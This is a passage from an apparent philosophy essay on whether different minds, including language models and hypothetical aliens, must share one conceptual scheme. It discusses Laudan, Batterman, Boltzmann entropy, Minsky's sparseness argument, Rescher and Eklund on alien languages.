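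Laudan's examples are a reason not to treat agreement among models as proof. Two language models trained on physics texts from the 1840s would presumably both place "aether" near "light" and "vibration". But most of the things on his list were hidden causes that scientists introduced to explain what they saw, so the realist's inference is safer for cats and trucks, which we can see. The planets are an intermediate case, because when the theory changed, astronomers still believed that Mars existed but no longer grouped it with the Sun. Success may therefore be better evidence that things exist than that people have grouped them correctly, and relativists are mainly concerned with the grouping.

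None of this shows that relativism is true, since someone can accept that a successful scheme may be wrong and still think exactly one scheme is right.

### A patchwork of theories

Physics gives some reason to doubt that there is a single best representation for all systems to approach. Physicists treat water as a continuous fluid when they design a pipe and as a collection of molecules when they study evaporation. They use Newton's mechanics for bridges, quantum mechanics for atoms and general relativity for black holes, and they have no accepted theory that combines the last two in every situation. Perhaps the best description of the world is a patchwork of theories, each with its own concepts and range of scales.

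The philosopher Robert Batterman argues in *The Devil in the Details* that neither of two neighboring theories is dispensable, even if the theory for the smaller scale contains the other as an approximation, because describing the borderline between them requires concepts from both. For example, rippling water focuses sunlight into bright curves on the floor of a swimming pool. A theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness along these curves. The wave theory predicts finite brightness with a pattern of fine fringes, but physicists still refer to the curves from the ray theory to describe how the fringes are arranged.

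Entropy raises a related problem. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is

S = k log W

where W is the number of microscopic states that count as the same large-scale state, and k is a constant. The result depends on how one groups the microscopic states. If a system has eight such states and one physicist groups the first with one other, its entropy is k log 2. If another physicist groups it with three others, its entropy is k log 4. Both have described the same state of the same system.

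The choice of grouping is less free than this suggests. For a gas with a fixed number of particles, dividing the possible states into smaller cells of equal size adds the same amount to every entropy, so the differences between entropies stay the same. Very few groupings allow useful predictions. Grouping states by energy and volume does, unlike grouping them at random, which is why Wentworth and Lorell can treat such quantities as candidates for concepts that any learner would find.

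Even if the patchwork view of theories is right, it does not show that different thinkers have different conceptual schemes. Every capable machine might learn the same patchwork and use each theory at the same scales, as human physicists do. Models would then have no single unified description to approach, contrary to one reading of the Platonic representation hypothesis, but their schemes would not conflict either. Relativists need different thinkers to apply rival concepts to the same things for the same purpose, and "fluid" and "molecule" are not rivals in this way.

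### Aliens who count

Scheme pluralism also concerns minds that nobody has built or met. Suppose a tenth of all possible designs for a capable mind would lead to a different scheme. If researchers picked 30 designs at random, the probability of missing every such design would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Agreement among the 30 would therefore be good evidence that different schemes are fairly rare, but it could not show that they are impossible, and a pluralist needs only one possible different scheme. Actual designs are also far from a random sample.

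Conclusions about all possible minds require an argument about what any mind must be like. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave two such arguments when writing about extraterrestrials in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). The first is that every intelligent being has limited time, space and materials, and needs ideas such as "thing" and "goal" to manage them. The second is that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that every search will find them early. He calls this *sparseness*.

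Minsky's evidence for sparseness comes from an experiment with Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols according to a list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand possible machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. All the machines that did anything interesting counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer.

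Minsky adds that no other system closely resembles arithmetic. Someone who leaves out the number 4 still needs an answer to two plus two, and if that answer is 5, then 5 has to be even. Fixing each such problem leads back to ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers.

The Turing machines had no training data, so shared data can't explain why they all counted. The format of their rules may explain part of the result, since a different format could make other behaviour simple. More importantly, counting is a special case, since Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers used the same arithmetic and still disagreed about which bodies were planets.

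Minsky's case for objects has a similar limit. He points out that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets. A mind that did not group features into objects would hardly ever meet the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. This is a good reason to think that any learner will group features into objects, but not that its objects will be the same as ours. Minsky calls his arguments "very weak", and allows that we might be unable to communicate with beings who had evolved far beyond us.

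Carl Sagan and others argued that aliens would share our science because they live in the same universe. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher named this the "one world, one science" argument and rejected it. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he argues that science always results from an interaction between nature and the beings who study it, so it depends on their bodies and societies as well as on nature. He concludes that we should presume alien science is beyond our intellectual reach.

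That conclusion goes further than the premise. Blind creatures in a deep ocean might study currents for centuries before they suspected that there were stars. Their science would cover different subjects from ours, but we could presumably learn what they knew about currents. Rescher also needs to show that their concepts would divide things up differently from ours, in ways we couldn't follow. And he faces a version of Davidson's question about why we should call something a science if we could never understand any of it. Minsky likewise argues that there is no reason to call stones or storms intelligent if nobody can say how their "intelligence" resembles ours.

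Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, describes more precisely how a language could differ from ours. He starts from work by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, and separates three cases:

- The language has strange predicates, like Goodman's "grue", but uses them as we use ours.
- Its sentences consist of parts that are neither names nor predicates, nor anything else in our grammar.
- It has no sentences that are true or false. What takes their place might express, for example, a complicated constraint on probabilities.

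Eklund thinks languages with grue-like predicates are clearly possible, but he does not count them as truly alien, because their structure is familiar. He believes the other two kinds are also possible, though he sees complications. He doesn't claim that any current AI system uses such a language. Systems that learn from human text seem unlikely to use a language without sentences.

Davidson's original argument is about languages that are "largely true but not translatable", so it does not cover a language without true or false sentences. Similarity tests would not necessarily detect such a language either. They compare distances between vectors, and two systems might have the same distances even if one used its vectors to state facts and the other used them in a way that has no counterpart in human speech.

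In discussing theories of meaning, Eklund also observes that a merely possible case can refute a claim about what must be so. One coherent example of an alien scheme would then be enough for the pluralist, even if every machine ever built turned out alike. Davidson would say that anyone who describes the example in English has begun to translate it. But one can describe the general form of a language without being able to translate its sentences. In Eklund's third case, for example, we can say in English that an utterance constrains probabilities without being able to say which constraint it expresses.
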